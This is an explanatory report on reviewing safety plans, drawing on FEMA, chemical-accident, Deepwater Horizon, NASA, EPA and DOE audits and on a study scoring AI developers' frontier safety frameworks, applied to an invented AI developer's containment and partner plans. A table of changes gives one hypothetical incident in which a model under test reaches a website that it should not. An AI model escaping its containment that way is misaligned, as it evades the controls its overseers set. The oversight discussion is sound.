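The rise in joint exercises reflects a single government-wide exercise that FEMA ran in May 2004. Among the other elements, agencies doubled their results on two they could complete by writing a rule or a list. Their results on the last three barely changed, probably because those require hard choices or facts from outside the planning office. A partner that has to improve its score quickly is also likely to improve mainly on the elements it can complete by writing a rule or a list.

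GAO also surveyed 23 agencies about eight sound planning practices and asked for supporting documents. Fourteen agencies said they had determined the dependencies of each essential function, but none could adequately document it. Seventeen reported a strategy for validating their plan, but only one had adequate documents. The agencies without adequate documents may still have answered correctly, but as GAO pointed out, an agency is unlikely to do a thorough risk analysis without writing anything down.

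FEMA nevertheless decided to rely on agencies' own reports. In July 2004 its parent department had promised an online system for reporting readiness, followed by an independent check of each agency's self-assessment. FEMA officials later dropped the check, saying that the exercise and a training programme had improved readiness. The department added that it intended the system to show senior officials the status of plans in near real time, and had never meant it for assessing them. GAO replied that FEMA should use the system for oversight anyway and recommended procedures to verify the data. It also asked for short-term oversight, guidance on working from home in an emergency, and a schedule for a White House review of essential functions.

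FEMA's point about exercises was reasonable, because they can expose problems that no one would find by reading a plan. The May 2004 exercise sent at least 3,500 people to more than 100 sites, and FEMA had also begun to assess some sites itself. But FEMA officials judged the exercise a success from reports by the participating agencies, so the exercise could not replace an independent check.

The guidance improved. In June 2004 FEMA added steps for ranking essential functions and identifying dependencies. In January 2005 the White House named eight national functions and asked agencies to link their functions to them and name the partners they needed. It also planned for an interagency group to validate the answers, but set no dates for the later stages. By April 2005 FEMA had built the reporting system and expected it to be running by October.

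### Comparing the plan with the work

To check a plan against the work, the reader should start with the job before opening the plan. People who do the work describe each step, including setting up, cleaning and what they do when the weather turns bad or a machine breaks. The reader writes down what could go wrong at each step, then looks for those hazards in the plan. Anyone who reads the plan first will tend to think of the hazards already in it.

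A generalist can check that a plan is complete for familiar work such as moving office furniture. For other work, a useful test is whether the person checking can name the main hazards before opening the plan. If not, the lead organisation needs someone who can, even if it has to hire that person for a few days.

A fatal explosion in Hawaii in 2011 shows what can happen without such a person. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported its findings in *Donaldson Enterprises, Inc. Fireworks Disposal Explosion and Fire* (2013). VSE, a company that managed seized property for the US Treasury, had hired Donaldson Enterprises to destroy illegally imported fireworks. Donaldson specialised in clearing unexploded bombs and shells and had never disposed of fireworks. VSE's purchasing staff didn't know that, and they had no training in fireworks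 disposal. They chose Donaldson because it already stored the fireworks and offered the lowest price and the shortest schedule.

Donaldson wrote a brief hazard review when it won the work. Its crew began by soaking whole firework tubes in diesel and burning them at a shooting range. Some exploded as they burned, so in the summer of 2010 the crew started cutting the tubes open by hand to separate the black powder from the shells. In early 2011 Donaldson changed the method again to burn more shells at once, and boxes of powder and shells accumulated in its explosives store. The hazard review did not cover the dangers of cutting the fireworks open or of collecting their contents.

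VSE knew about the first change and received an email about the second, but questioned neither. On 8 April 2011 heavy rain drove the crew inside with the boxes, and an explosion killed five people.

The hazard review came before the cutting began, so part of the failure was not keeping the plan up to date. But VSE heard about the changes and had no one reviewing them who would have asked where all the powder was going.

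A better checklist might not have helped, because there were few rules or standards to base one on. The workplace safety regulator's rule on highly hazardous processes, which requires formal hazard analysis and a safety review of changes, covered making fireworks but not disposing of them. The state's permit authorised burning but did not address cutting or soaking. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no regulation or industry standard that adequately covered the job. A plan for unusual work can therefore meet every outside requirement and still omit a deadly hazard.

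VSE's federal contract had no provisions for using experts to help choose and oversee subcontractors who handled explosives, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. The Board's *Contractor Safety Digest* reports that the Treasury later adopted a formal policy requiring strict safety provisions on choosing and overseeing subcontractors in contracts and subcontracts for such work. Other lead organisations can include the expert's time in the contract from the start, so that the money is already available if a safety concern arises.

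### Checking where two plans meet

In the boundary pass, the reader first lists everything that crosses between the two organisations, such as people, equipment, energy, data and instructions. For each item, the reader then checks both plans to find out who controls the hazard, who would notice a failure, who can stop the work and who tells the other organisation.

If neither plan assigns a task to anyone, the gap is easy to see. It is easier to miss when each plan assigns the task to the other organisation, because each plan looks complete by itself. If both organisations claim the task, workers could receive conflicting orders in an emergency.

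The lead organisation has to run this pass because it is often the only party that holds both plans. It should still bring people from each side into the same room, since they may use the same word differently. One engineer may call a machine "isolated" when it has no internet connection, while another may use the word when a firewall blocks most of the traffic.

Plan B, from the evaluation partner, passed the checklist but is incomplete. It is sensible in what it covers, but it leaves the firewall settings to the owner of the rented machines, who doesn't have to give the AI developer a plan. The developer therefore has no document showing who checks those settings.

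Two organisations with separate safety systems can close such gaps with a bridging document, a short agreement on whose rules apply where and what each side must add. BP and the drilling contractor Transocean had one for the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people.

BP and Transocean had agreed that Transocean's safety system would govern drilling on the rig, with additions from BP. This was reasonable, because a crew can't follow two complete systems at once. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), senior managers from both companies signed the resulting five-page document. It centred on a table of six topics: fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving.

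Five of the six concern the safety of individual workers. Insurance Journal (2012) reported a preliminary finding that all six did, but the final report makes an exception for incident reporting, which can also cover major accidents. The document contained no measures to prevent a major accident such as a blowout, and its four logged revisions also dealt with personal safety.

In January 2010, BP had ranked loss of well control as one of its two highest major-accident risks in Gulf drilling, and it had put the Deepwater Horizon in its high-risk category. BP's procedures called for it to study such risks jointly with the contractor, but it never did so for its contracted rigs. The biggest concern in Transocean's review of well-control events in 2009 was gas driving drilling fluid up the pipe between the well and the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that a joint study could have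 brought that review to BP's attention.

A reader who began with the worst accident the two companies could cause together, and looked for it in the five pages of the bridging document, would have found the problem within minutes. Someone using a checklist could easily have approved the document, because it had signatures, a table of topics, a revision log and a joint steering team that was supposed to meet every quarter.

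A 2009 amendment to the drilling contract required methods for identifying and assessing major-accident hazards, but these requirements were not due to apply until September 2010, five months after the blowout. Anyone checking a plan should therefore check when each safety requirement takes effect as well as whether it is included. A better bridging document might not have prevented the accident, since the investigation also found problems with equipment changes, training and the way the crew interpreted a pressure test. But it would have given both companies a reason to discuss blowouts beforehand.

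### Scoring AI developers' safety frameworks from their text

AI developers publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, usually called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one and had done so. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

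They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 percent. One researcher gave the initial scores for three groups and another gave those for governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores.

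| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
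| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their standard is ambitious for such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks. Almost no framework described a process for finding new kinds of risk, and no company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

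The ranking warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Also, Anthropic's score is for a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The overall scores have the same weakness as the percentages for plans A and B. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16 percent overall, but for treating risks xAI scores only 5 percent and NVIDIA scores 14 percent. A reader who cares most about safeguards should use the risk-treatment column instead of the total.

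A more basic objection is that scoring a text rewards good writing. A company could raise its score by hiring a better author without changing how its engineers work, and a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. The study acknowledges much of this. It checks whether a framework describes a process, but can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could earn credit for defining a danger threshold that is far too high. It could also break its promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, yet released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

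Another rating gives the objection some support. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on some points, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording.

They reply that these frameworks are meant to contain explicit commitments. Outsiders can check whether a company that says it "will" pause development has done so, but a company that says it "may consider" a pause can carry on without breaking its word. The scoring therefore gives vague wording less credit, however elegant it is. Empty promises may also lead to fines, since California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation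 is still unclear.

This reply works better for low scores than for high ones. A low score means that outsiders have little to hold the company to, even if its private practice is excellent, while a high score means only that the company has made promises specific enough to check. A lead organisation therefore has good reason to send back a partner's plan if the text is poor, but a good text isn't enough for approval. The organisation still has to ask for the record of the last time someone carried out each must-have element.

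## Checking that a plan is still current

A plan that is complete in March may be out of date by June. The lead organisation can set dates for the plan's owner to check it against the work, even if nothing seems to have changed. It can also require partners to report changes as they happen and revise the plan straight away.

Most organisations need both reports of changes and scheduled reviews. A report arrives only if someone notices the change, realises that it matters and bothers to write. A scheduled review doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but if something changes in the week after a yearly review, the plan can stay wrong for 51 weeks.

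### Changes that should trigger a review

If the contract asks only for reports of "significant changes", the partner decides what is significant. A safer contract lists the kinds of change that matter, with examples.

| Change | Example | Who probably knows first | What to check in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment or software | The owner of rented test machines installs a different firewall | The partner or its supplier | Isolation steps and shutdown times |
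| A more capable AI model | The next model is much better at finding flaws in software | The AI developer | Whether the containment measures would still hold |
| New staff or subcontractors | The night-shift supervisor leaves | The partner | Names, training and who can stop the work |
| A new hazard | A revised map puts a data centre in a flood zone | An outside body | Whether the plan covers the hazard at all |
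| An incident | A model under test reaches a website that it should not | Whoever is on duty | The measure that failed |

An evaluation partner's containment plan can go out of date even if nothing changes at the partner, because the AI developer's next model is more capable. Only the developer knows this, so the duty to report should not fall entirely on the partner. Before handing over the new model, the developer should describe the model's relevant abilities to each partner that will test it, and wait for the partner to confirm or revise its plan.

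New hazards are easy to miss because neither organisation causes them, so someone should be assigned to look for them. After an incident, the lead organisation should review every plan that relies on the measure that failed, including the plans of partners that had no incident.

### How many plans are out of date on an average day

A simple model helps to compare the two methods. Suppose changes affect a plan at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. Each change makes the plan outdated until the next review, and reviews are *T* years apart. The chance that nothing has changed by *t* years after a review is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that the plan is outdated by then is 1 − e^(−rt). This is zero just after a review and rises until the next one. Its average over the whole interval is

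average share outdated = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If review dates fall evenly over the year, this is also the share of all plans that are outdated on any given day.

With two changes a year and a yearly review, *rT* is 2 and the share is 1 − 0.865/2, or about 57 percent. Quarterly review reduces *rT* to 0.5 and the share to about 21 percent. If reviews stay yearly but partners report 80 percent of changes and revise their plans at once, only the unreported changes, 0.4 a year, can leave a plan outdated, and the share is about 18 percent.

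For the invented AI developer's 60 plans, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Share outdated | Outdated plans out of 60 | Extra work each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 57% | 34 | None |
| Quarterly review | 21% | 13 | 180 reviews |
| Yearly review, 80% of changes reported | 18% | 11 | 96 reports |
| Quarterly review, 80% of changes reported | 5% | 3 | 180 reviews and 96 reports |

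The developer's team has 189 working days left after its yearly reading and visits. If a review takes one day and a change report takes half a day, quarterly reviews would take 180 of those days. Change reports would take 48 days and leave slightly fewer plans outdated. The developer could add quarterly reviews for just its nine Class 1 plans, which would take another 27 days and reduce the average number of outdated Class 1 plans from 1.6 to 0.4.

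In this model, the share depends only on *rT*, the expected number of changes between reviews. The review interval should therefore depend on how fast the work changes as well as on how dangerous it is. If a test environment changes six times a year and nobody reports the changes, its plan is outdated 83 percent of the time under yearly review. Reviewing it every six months only lowers this to 68 percent, while monthly reviews lower it to 21 percent. A plan for work that changes once every five years is outdated only 9 percent of the time under yearly review.

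The developer can estimate both rates from its own reviews. If it finds 40 changes in a year's reviews of 20 plans, and partners had already reported 32 of them, then *r* is 2 and the reporting rate is 80 percent. The estimate of *r* is probably too low and the reporting rate too high, because the count leaves out changes that neither the partner nor the reviewer noticed.

### Where the model goes wrong

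The good result for change reports assumes, optimistically, that partners report 80 percent of changes and that someone revises the plan at once. If partners report only half of changes, the share of outdated plans rises from 18 to 37 percent. If they report 80 percent but each revision takes a month, the share rises to about 27 percent. A report may also lead to no revision at all, as in the Hawaii fireworks case.

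The model also treats unreported changes as no worse than the others. In practice they may be the most dangerous, because a partner has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing change and may not know what its subcontractors have changed. A wrong telephone number also counts the same as a missing hazard. The developer can partly correct for this by counting only changes that affect must-have elements, which gives a lower *r* and a more useful answer.

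Changes don't happen independently either. A takeover might bring new managers, software and subcontractors to one partner in the same month. For a single plan, this makes the average better than the model predicts, because five changes at once outdate the plan only once. But a change at a shared supplier can outdate ten plans in a morning, so the yearly average might look acceptable even if many plans are out of date in the worst week.

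The two remaining assumptions are that reviews happen on time and that they find whatever has changed. Audits of two US agencies give reason to doubt both.

### NASA's overdue contingency plans

NASA required the owner of each information system to review its contingency plan, which explains how to restore the system after a disruption, at least once a year and whenever a significant change affected any part of it.

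The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2020) examined six of the agency's more than 450 systems, including three operated by contractors. Four of the six had no current contingency plan available. The owners of three of these updated their plans during the audit, after relying on outdated ones for up to four years. The fourth system still relied on a plan from 2016.

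The auditors found several causes. Local security officers often oversaw many systems and did not always have the resources to check the records. NASA's central database for security plans let officials authorise a system to operate even when its information was missing or outdated. The staff of two systems had not kept their plans up to date in the database because outside organisations ran those systems. A third team worried that too many people could see the data. The office in charge of information technology had also not reviewed 27 of its own 45 security handbooks and similar documents for more than a year, and it had no reliable list of those due for review.

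An overdue plan may still be right, but without a review NASA could not tell which ones were. The auditors did not report comparing each old plan with the system it covered.

The inspector general made nine recommendations. Several concerned tracking:

- NASA's oversight process should identify overdue assessments of security controls and start corrective action promptly.
- The central database should hold all security plans and up-to-date contingency plans.
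- NASA should study whether the database could block a system's authorisation until the required fields were complete.
- Officials should formally review contingency plans every year, concentrating on changes in essential functions, test results, names and contact details, and vital records.

MeriTalk reported that NASA agreed to all nine recommendations from the 2020 audit and planned to finish by October 2021. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Open Recommendations as of April 15, 2021* (2021) listed six as still open, including both that dealt directly with contingency plans. A year later, the public list, *Open Recommendations as of April 15, 2022* (2022), included only one of the nine, on the yearly review of handbooks. But that list left out 48 recommendations from various audits because NASA considered them classified or sensitive, so others from the 2020 audit may still have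 been open. NASA had closed the handbook recommendation by the time of *Open Recommendations as of January 18, 2023* (2023).

The underlying problem continued. The same 2023 list included new recommendations from December 2022, in which the inspector general asked NASA to watch for overdue authorisations and ensure that staff reviewed every system's business impact assessment each year. This assessment sets out what a disruption would affect and how long the system can be down.

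The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2025) found that three of four sampled systems lacked a comprehensive, up-to-date business impact assessment. Two had no current, approved risk assessment in the database, and the owners of one of those had not assessed its risks since 2016. NASA had improved in other ways. The inspector general had raised NASA's overall rating from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the agency had carried out 22 of 27 open recommendations over two years. The two evaluations show that an agency can close a recommendation about yearly reviews and still have reviews that are years late. They can't show whether the share of outdated documents fell, because the samples were small and hand-picked and the evaluations looked at different documents.

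One overdue check can also affect many plans. Cowing (2020), in *FYI*, a post on the independent website NASA Watch, quotes another of the inspector general's findings, that NASA had not assessed its agency-wide control for monitoring information systems since April 2015, when assessors found it deficient. Any security plan that relied on that control depended on an assessment more than five years old.

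Some cloud services use automated monitoring, which can shorten the time between checks to days or less. But someone still has to decide what to monitor and who responds. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the US Government Accountability Office found NASA had not documented monitoring strategies for individual systems because staff lacked guidance on how to do so.

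### Regular reviews that missed floods and fires

Even regular reviews can miss a hazard, as happened in Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for cleaning up contaminated land. Some Superfund sites, such as old air bases and weapons plants, belong to other parts of the government. If enough contamination remains after a cleanup to restrict how people can use the land, the agency in charge of the site must review the cleanup measures every five years. Under EPA guidance, these reviews should address natural disasters.

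The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Risks to Federal Facility Superfund Site Remedies from Inland Flooding* (2026) and a companion report, *Evaluation of Risks to Federal Facility Superfund Site Remedies from Wildfires* (2026), checked whether the reviews did so. The inspector general's staff used maps to find the government-owned sites at risk, then read each site's latest review from 2021 to 2025 where they could get one.

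| | Inland flooding | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|
| Sites mapped | 148 | 155 |
| Sites at risk | 47 | 31 |
| At-risk sites with a review to read | 37 | 24 |
| Reviews that acknowledged the risk | 21 | 8 |
| Reviews that did not | 16 | 16 |

Forty-three percent of the reviews left out a flood risk, and 67 percent left out a wildfire risk. The test was lenient, since a review passed if it acknowledged the possible effects, even if no one had prepared for them.

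But these omissions don't prove that the sites were unprotected. A site might have good flood defences that its reviewer didn't mention, and the EPA told the Associated Press that it routinely considers extreme weather when it plans and carries out cleanups. The maps were also coarse. The sites average more than 6,000 acres, and the wildfire test could count a whole site as threatened if any part of it was in a fire-prone area, even if the contaminated part was some distance away.

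The omissions are still a problem because nobody reading the review from a distance can tell whether the reviewer dismissed a hazard or never considered it. A reviewer who had ruled out flooding could have said so in one sentence. Betsy Southerland, a former EPA official, took the more pessimistic view and told the Associated Press that site managers were not planning protective measures.

The inspector general's reports don't explain why reviewers left these hazards out. One likely reason is that a five-year review assesses how the cleanup measures have performed. If a site hasn't flooded in those five years, its performance records contain nothing about floods. Erin Barnes-Weaver, discussing the reports in Federal News Network's *Extreme weather is forcing federal agencies to rethink who bears the risk* (2026), recommended also using the reviews to look ahead and prepare for disasters.

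A record without incidents can also be partly due to luck. In 2024 Hurricane Helene passed over or near several government-owned sites whose reviews had not addressed inland flooding, but no one reported a release of contaminants. In 2017, by contrast, flooding after Hurricane Harvey released toxic dioxins from a waste site on the San Jacinto River in Texas.

More frequent reviews would not have solved this, because reviewers who never ask about floods will miss them whether they review the plan every year or every five years. The formula assumes that each review makes the plan current again, which is not true for a hazard that reviewers overlook. A written instruction was not enough either, since reviewers already had EPA guidance to consider natural disasters.

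A distant lead organisation can copy the inspector general's method. Staff used mapping software and existing government data to find the sites at risk, then looked for each hazard in the documents. Similarly, whenever the AI developer finishes a new model, it could list the abilities that the previous model lacked and search every containment plan for measures against each one. It could also add a question to its review form about which hazards have become more likely since the last review and where the reviewer looked for them. Reviewers could answer "None" only if they named a source.

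### Telling a real review from a new date

A partner under pressure to meet a review date can change the date on the cover without reviewing the plan. A few details make this harder to do and easier to notice.

A version number is useful if it comes with a log of what changed and why. The number should go up only when the content changes. If a review finds nothing to change, the log should still record who compared the plan with the work, on what day, and what they looked at. If a partner has to issue a new version every year, it will make small edits just to have something to show.

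A plan with only a review date stays in force if nobody reviews it. Once an expiry date passes, the work should stop unless a named manager signs a short extension. However, a clerical delay may then stop safe work, and managers who face this often will start granting extensions automatically. It therefore seems best to reserve strict expiry dates for Class 1 plans and allow only one extension.

The approver should be someone who understands the work, has the authority to refuse approval and did not write the plan. The lead organisation can phone the approver and ask what has changed since the last version and what would have made them refuse it. Someone who reviewed the plan properly can usually answer in a few minutes.

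Several signs suggest that someone has only changed the date:

- Software that compares two documents finds no difference apart from the date.
- The plan names people who have left, or equipment that the partner has replaced.
- The plan cites a standard that is no longer in force.
- One person approved a dozen plans on the same afternoon.
- The lead organisation knows of a change that the new version doesn't mention.

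The 2020 NASA audit found similar signs. Security assessments for three of the six systems cited expired guidance, and the records for another did not show that it had a new owner. In one case, assessors had marked a requirement as satisfied based on a draft contingency plan. Because the record looked fine, nobody acted, and the system ran for almost two years without a final, approved plan. A register should therefore record whether each version is a draft, and drafts should not be counted as plans.

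A plan can stay unchanged even when the partner has reviewed it honestly. With two changes a year, the model gives a 14 percent chance that nothing changes in a given year, so a few of the developer's 60 plans should stay the same. The chance of no changes in three years is only about 1 in 400. The NASA Office of Inspector General notes, in a memo about a contractor-operated system, that NIST's requirements treat security plans as "living documents". If a partner's plan hasn't changed in three years, the lead organisation should ask for evidence that the work hasn't changed either, such as purchase records, staff lists or an evaluation partner's dated records of its network settings.

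The lead organisation can also use its own changes as a test. Suppose the AI developer appoints a new emergency contact in April and tells all 40 partners. Any plan with a review date after April that still lists the old contact has not had a proper review. The developer would want to correct the telephone number anyway, but it can also use the mistake to identify which plans to read again from the beginning.

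## Judging a contractor's own assurance system

A review can confirm that a plan matches the work, but the plan protects nobody if people ignore it. Usually only the contractor has staff on every shift who can see whether people follow it. A contractor assurance system is the contractor's own arrangements for checking its work, reporting problems and correcting them. If the system works, the lead organisation can learn much of what it needs from the contractor's records, which may otherwise be falsely reassuring.

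### How an assurance system works

Suppose an electrician working for the invented AI developer's data-centre contractor opens a cabinet that the work permit lists as isolated, and finds it live. Nobody is hurt. A good assurance system would then work as follows:

1. The electrician reports the problem, and a supervisor enters it in a log of issues.
2. A manager ranks it by the harm it could have caused.
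3. Because the rank is high, the contractor looks for the cause, which turns out to be a drawing that nobody updated when the cabinet moved.
4. Someone corrects the drawing, and looks for other drawings with the same fault.
5. A second person confirms that the correction worked before closing the issue.
6. The contractor tells the developer and its own crews at other sites.

The contractor also carries out self-assessments, which are planned searches for unreported problems. A failure early in the sequence of reporting, ranking and finding the cause undermines the later steps. Managers can't rank a problem that nobody reported, and if they rank a problem too low, nobody looks for its cause.

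The US Department of Energy (DOE) requires a contractor's assurance system to have six elements, which GAO lists in its August 2026 review of nuclear cleanup. The contractor needs a way to test whether the system works, credible self-assessments that cover the most dangerous activities, and a log that ranks issues by risk. It must also communicate promptly with the government's contracting officer, use lessons learned to plan future work, and set measures and targets that allow comparison with others. Contractors decide how to meet these requirements. They submit a description of their system for approval, usually within 60 to 180 days of winning the contract, and must give notice before making significant changes.

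### Why the department relies on these systems

DOE's cleanup office is responsible for 15 sites, where contractors employ more than 25,000 people. In 2023 the office said it needed 1,515 staff of its own, but its staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal year 2023 to 856 in fiscal year 2025, or about one for every 29 contractor employees. At the end of fiscal year 2025, 46 percent of posts were vacant at the field office for Hanford, in Washington State, 38 percent at Idaho, 62 percent at Los Alamos and 39 percent at headquarters.

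The contractors also find far more problems than these officials could track. One Hanford contractor identified 2,734 issues in fiscal year 2024. The field office tracked 346 issues for that contractor that year, and headquarters tracked 64 across the whole cleanup programme for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Under DOE policy, officials therefore use information from the assurance systems to decide where to look and how closely. However good a contractor's system seems, they must still carry out a minimum programme of their own checks and confirm that safety controls at nuclear facilities work. This is a sensible way to use a few inspectors if someone has established that the contractor's information is reliable, but establishing that also takes staff. Officials told GAO that they expect to rely more on assurance systems because they are short of staff. They therefore need good systems, but the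 shortage is no evidence that the existing ones are good.

### What GAO found at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos

GAO examined one large cleanup contract at each of the three sites. Field offices and contractors had sent headquarters declarations on whether each assurance system was effective. The latest available covered 2021 and 2022. Hanford and Idaho declared their systems effective, while the Los Alamos field office did not reach a conclusion. None of the declarations defined "effective" or gave criteria for it. GAO could not determine how the offices had reached their conclusions, and the declarations also described poor performance.

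At Hanford, the field office called the contractor's system "fully implemented", but it had also demanded a corrective action plan after poor planning and conduct of work led to several incidents. Such a plan lists each gap with an owner, a remedy and a deadline. In January 2024 the contractor reviewed 33 issues from its two most serious levels, dating from January 2022 to October 2023. Officials described the top level as problems that should never recur, and the second as typically involving misuse of resources. The contractor found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of the 33 issues, or 39 percent.

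The percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 33 issues. If the contractor picked them at random, the true share is probably between about 25 and 56 percent. Even at 25 percent, officials could not trust a "closed" label on a serious issue. A separate review found that the contractor's root cause analyses lacked detail and supporting logic, which led to inadequate corrections. The contractor did look for bad closures and find them, which counts partly in the system's favour, but some of the issues were two years old by then.

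The Idaho field office declared that its contractor's system provided evidence of safe and compliant work, but cited no objective evidence. The same declaration mentioned a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy. The 15 radiological events that headquarters didn't know about happened later, between June 2024 and February 2025. Most occurred during routine work, and they included workers not wearing dosimeters, which measure radiation dose, or not respecting radiological boundaries. An Idaho official presented these events as an example of the system exposing a bad trend. GAO points out that one could also call the system ineffective, because 15 events happened before anyone identified the trend.

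The Los Alamos field office had hired an independent reviewer, and the office's declaration was the most informative of the three. In it, the office reported that the contractor lacked effective processes for finding its own significant problems, and that the contractor's measures were too basic to give much warning of risk. Another review in 2023, which the contractor's senior managers had requested, found that staff were reluctant to enter issues in the log and that managers pressed for low rankings. That year the contractor also discovered that some workers were not properly qualified for their tasks, including handling nuclear materials. The problem affected three nuclear facilities and led to a stop-work order that delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

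Headquarters had received the Los Alamos declaration, but its officials told GAO that they were not familiar with the concerns. They had asked for the declarations in April 2023 without knowing when or how they would assess them. Headquarters also wrote no schedules for assessing field offices from 2020 to 2023, and it didn't follow the ones it wrote for 2024 and 2025.

The three contracts were hand-picked, so they can't show how common these failures are. But GAO also cites a broader 2024 assessment by DOE's independent assessment office, which took a representative sample of about 4,000 issues at nine sites and found that contractors had managed 25 percent of them inadequately. In 2022 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reported that the department lacked consistent criteria for judging assurance systems. The department agreed to develop some, but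 in January 2026 headquarters officials knew of no concrete steps to do so.

Without criteria, people who see the same systems can also rate them differently. In a March 2026 survey by an association of DOE contractors, 62 percent of the 37 contractor staff who replied called their systems "effective", while 67 percent of the 24 DOE officials chose "somewhat effective". With so few replies, the exact percentages mean little.

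### Defining "effective" and setting criteria

One workable definition is that an assurance system is effective if the contractor finds its serious problems before anyone else does, ranks them correctly, fixes them so they don't recur, and tells the lead organisation promptly. Each part of this definition needs a measure that the contractor could fail. The AI developer might use the following measures, although the thresholds are only illustrative.

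| Question | Measure | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contractor find its serious problems? | Share already in its log when an outside engineer finds them | At least 80% |
| Does it rank them correctly? | Share of sampled rankings with which an outside reader agrees | At least 90% |
| Does it notice patterns? | Similar events before it investigates a trend | No more than three in 90 days |
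| Do its corrections last? | Serious problems that recur within a year from the same cause | None |
| Does the developer hear about them? | Time from discovery of a serious problem to notice | One working day |

The criterion on patterns would have settled the argument about Idaho. Fifteen events in eight months is about one every 16 days, so at a steady rate the third event would have come within about seven weeks and required an investigation. The contractor would have failed if it had waited for the fifteenth.

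To apply the first criterion, the developer sends its outside electrical engineer to look for serious problems without seeing the contractor's log. Suppose the engineer finds 10, of which the contractor had already logged six. The contractor's detection rate is about 60 percent, so the contractor fails the criterion. If the log contains 30 serious problems, the estimated total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, so about 20 are missing from the log. As with the estimate of missing partners, the true number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the obvious problems.

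The number of issues in the log is a poor criterion. The Hanford contractor's count fell by 30 percent in a year, from 2,734 to 1,908, which could mean safer work or less reporting. The number of self-assessments is also a poor criterion, and officials warned GAO that counting them could encourage quantity over quality. One field office agreed with its contractor's decision to carry out fewer, better ones.

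The developer should also agree on one ranking scale with all its contractors. At Idaho the contractor used five levels of significance and the field office three, and at Los Alamos the contractor used three and the field office four. When scales differ, officials have to translate the rankings before comparing them. Hanford's field office introduced standard terms for all its contractors in 2022. This was difficult because contractors doing similar work disagreed, but the office can now compare them and follow trends across the site. Agreeing on a scale before signing a contract is much easier than changing procedures halfway through.

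### Checking the log against the work

A lead organisation that reads only the log will learn only about problems that someone chose to enter. It should begin with other records, such as permits, first-aid entries, repair requests and shift notes, and look for the matching issues in the log. If a shift note mentions a live cabinet and the log doesn't, someone left the problem out. It can then trace some logged issues back to the work by asking for the corrected drawing or the new training record.

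Low-ranked issues are worth sampling separately because they receive the least scrutiny. In the 2024 assessment, four DOE contractors had labelled hundreds of nuclear safety violations and shortcomings as optional improvements, lessons learned or suggestions, and so dealt with them late or not at all. Suppose the AI developer samples 30 of the 400 low-ranked issues in its contractor's log and an outside engineer thinks three of them were serious. At that rate of 10 percent, the 400 might include about 40 underrated problems.

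Officials at one field office told GAO that one contractor had ranked an issue too low in seriousness, while another had ranked one too high and wasted effort on an in-depth analysis. The reader should record both kinds of error, because a contractor criticised only for low rankings will start ranking everything as serious. The lead organisation should also pick its own sample of closed issues to check.

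Records can't show why people stay silent. The Los Alamos review found reluctance to report and pressure from managers. The developer could look for the same signs by phoning a few workers without their managers present and asking each one what problem they last reported and what happened next. If nobody can remember reporting anything, the developer should not be reassured by an empty log.

### Comparing the contractor with public inspection records

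A regulator's files are outside a contractor's control, unlike the contractor's own log. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2019) used such files to check companies with large manufacturing or construction contracts from the US Department of Defense. GAO selected 192 companies with contracts in fiscal year 2017 and looked for them in five years of inspection data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator.

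Federal or state inspectors had visited 106 of the companies and cited 83 for violations, 52 of them for serious ones. The records of some of the serious violations describe accidents in which seven workers died, but they don't show whether the violations caused the deaths.

Matching records to companies was the hard part. The contracting data identified each company by its DUNS number, which inspectors had entered for only about 8 percent of manufacturing and construction inspections. The analysts used another database to convert each DUNS number into the company's tax number, which inspectors had entered for about a third. They then compared company names, allowing for differences in spelling, and searched the internet for links between parent companies and subsidiaries. This produced 90 matches. They sent the remaining names to OSHA, whose officials found another 16 companies that inspectors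 had visited.

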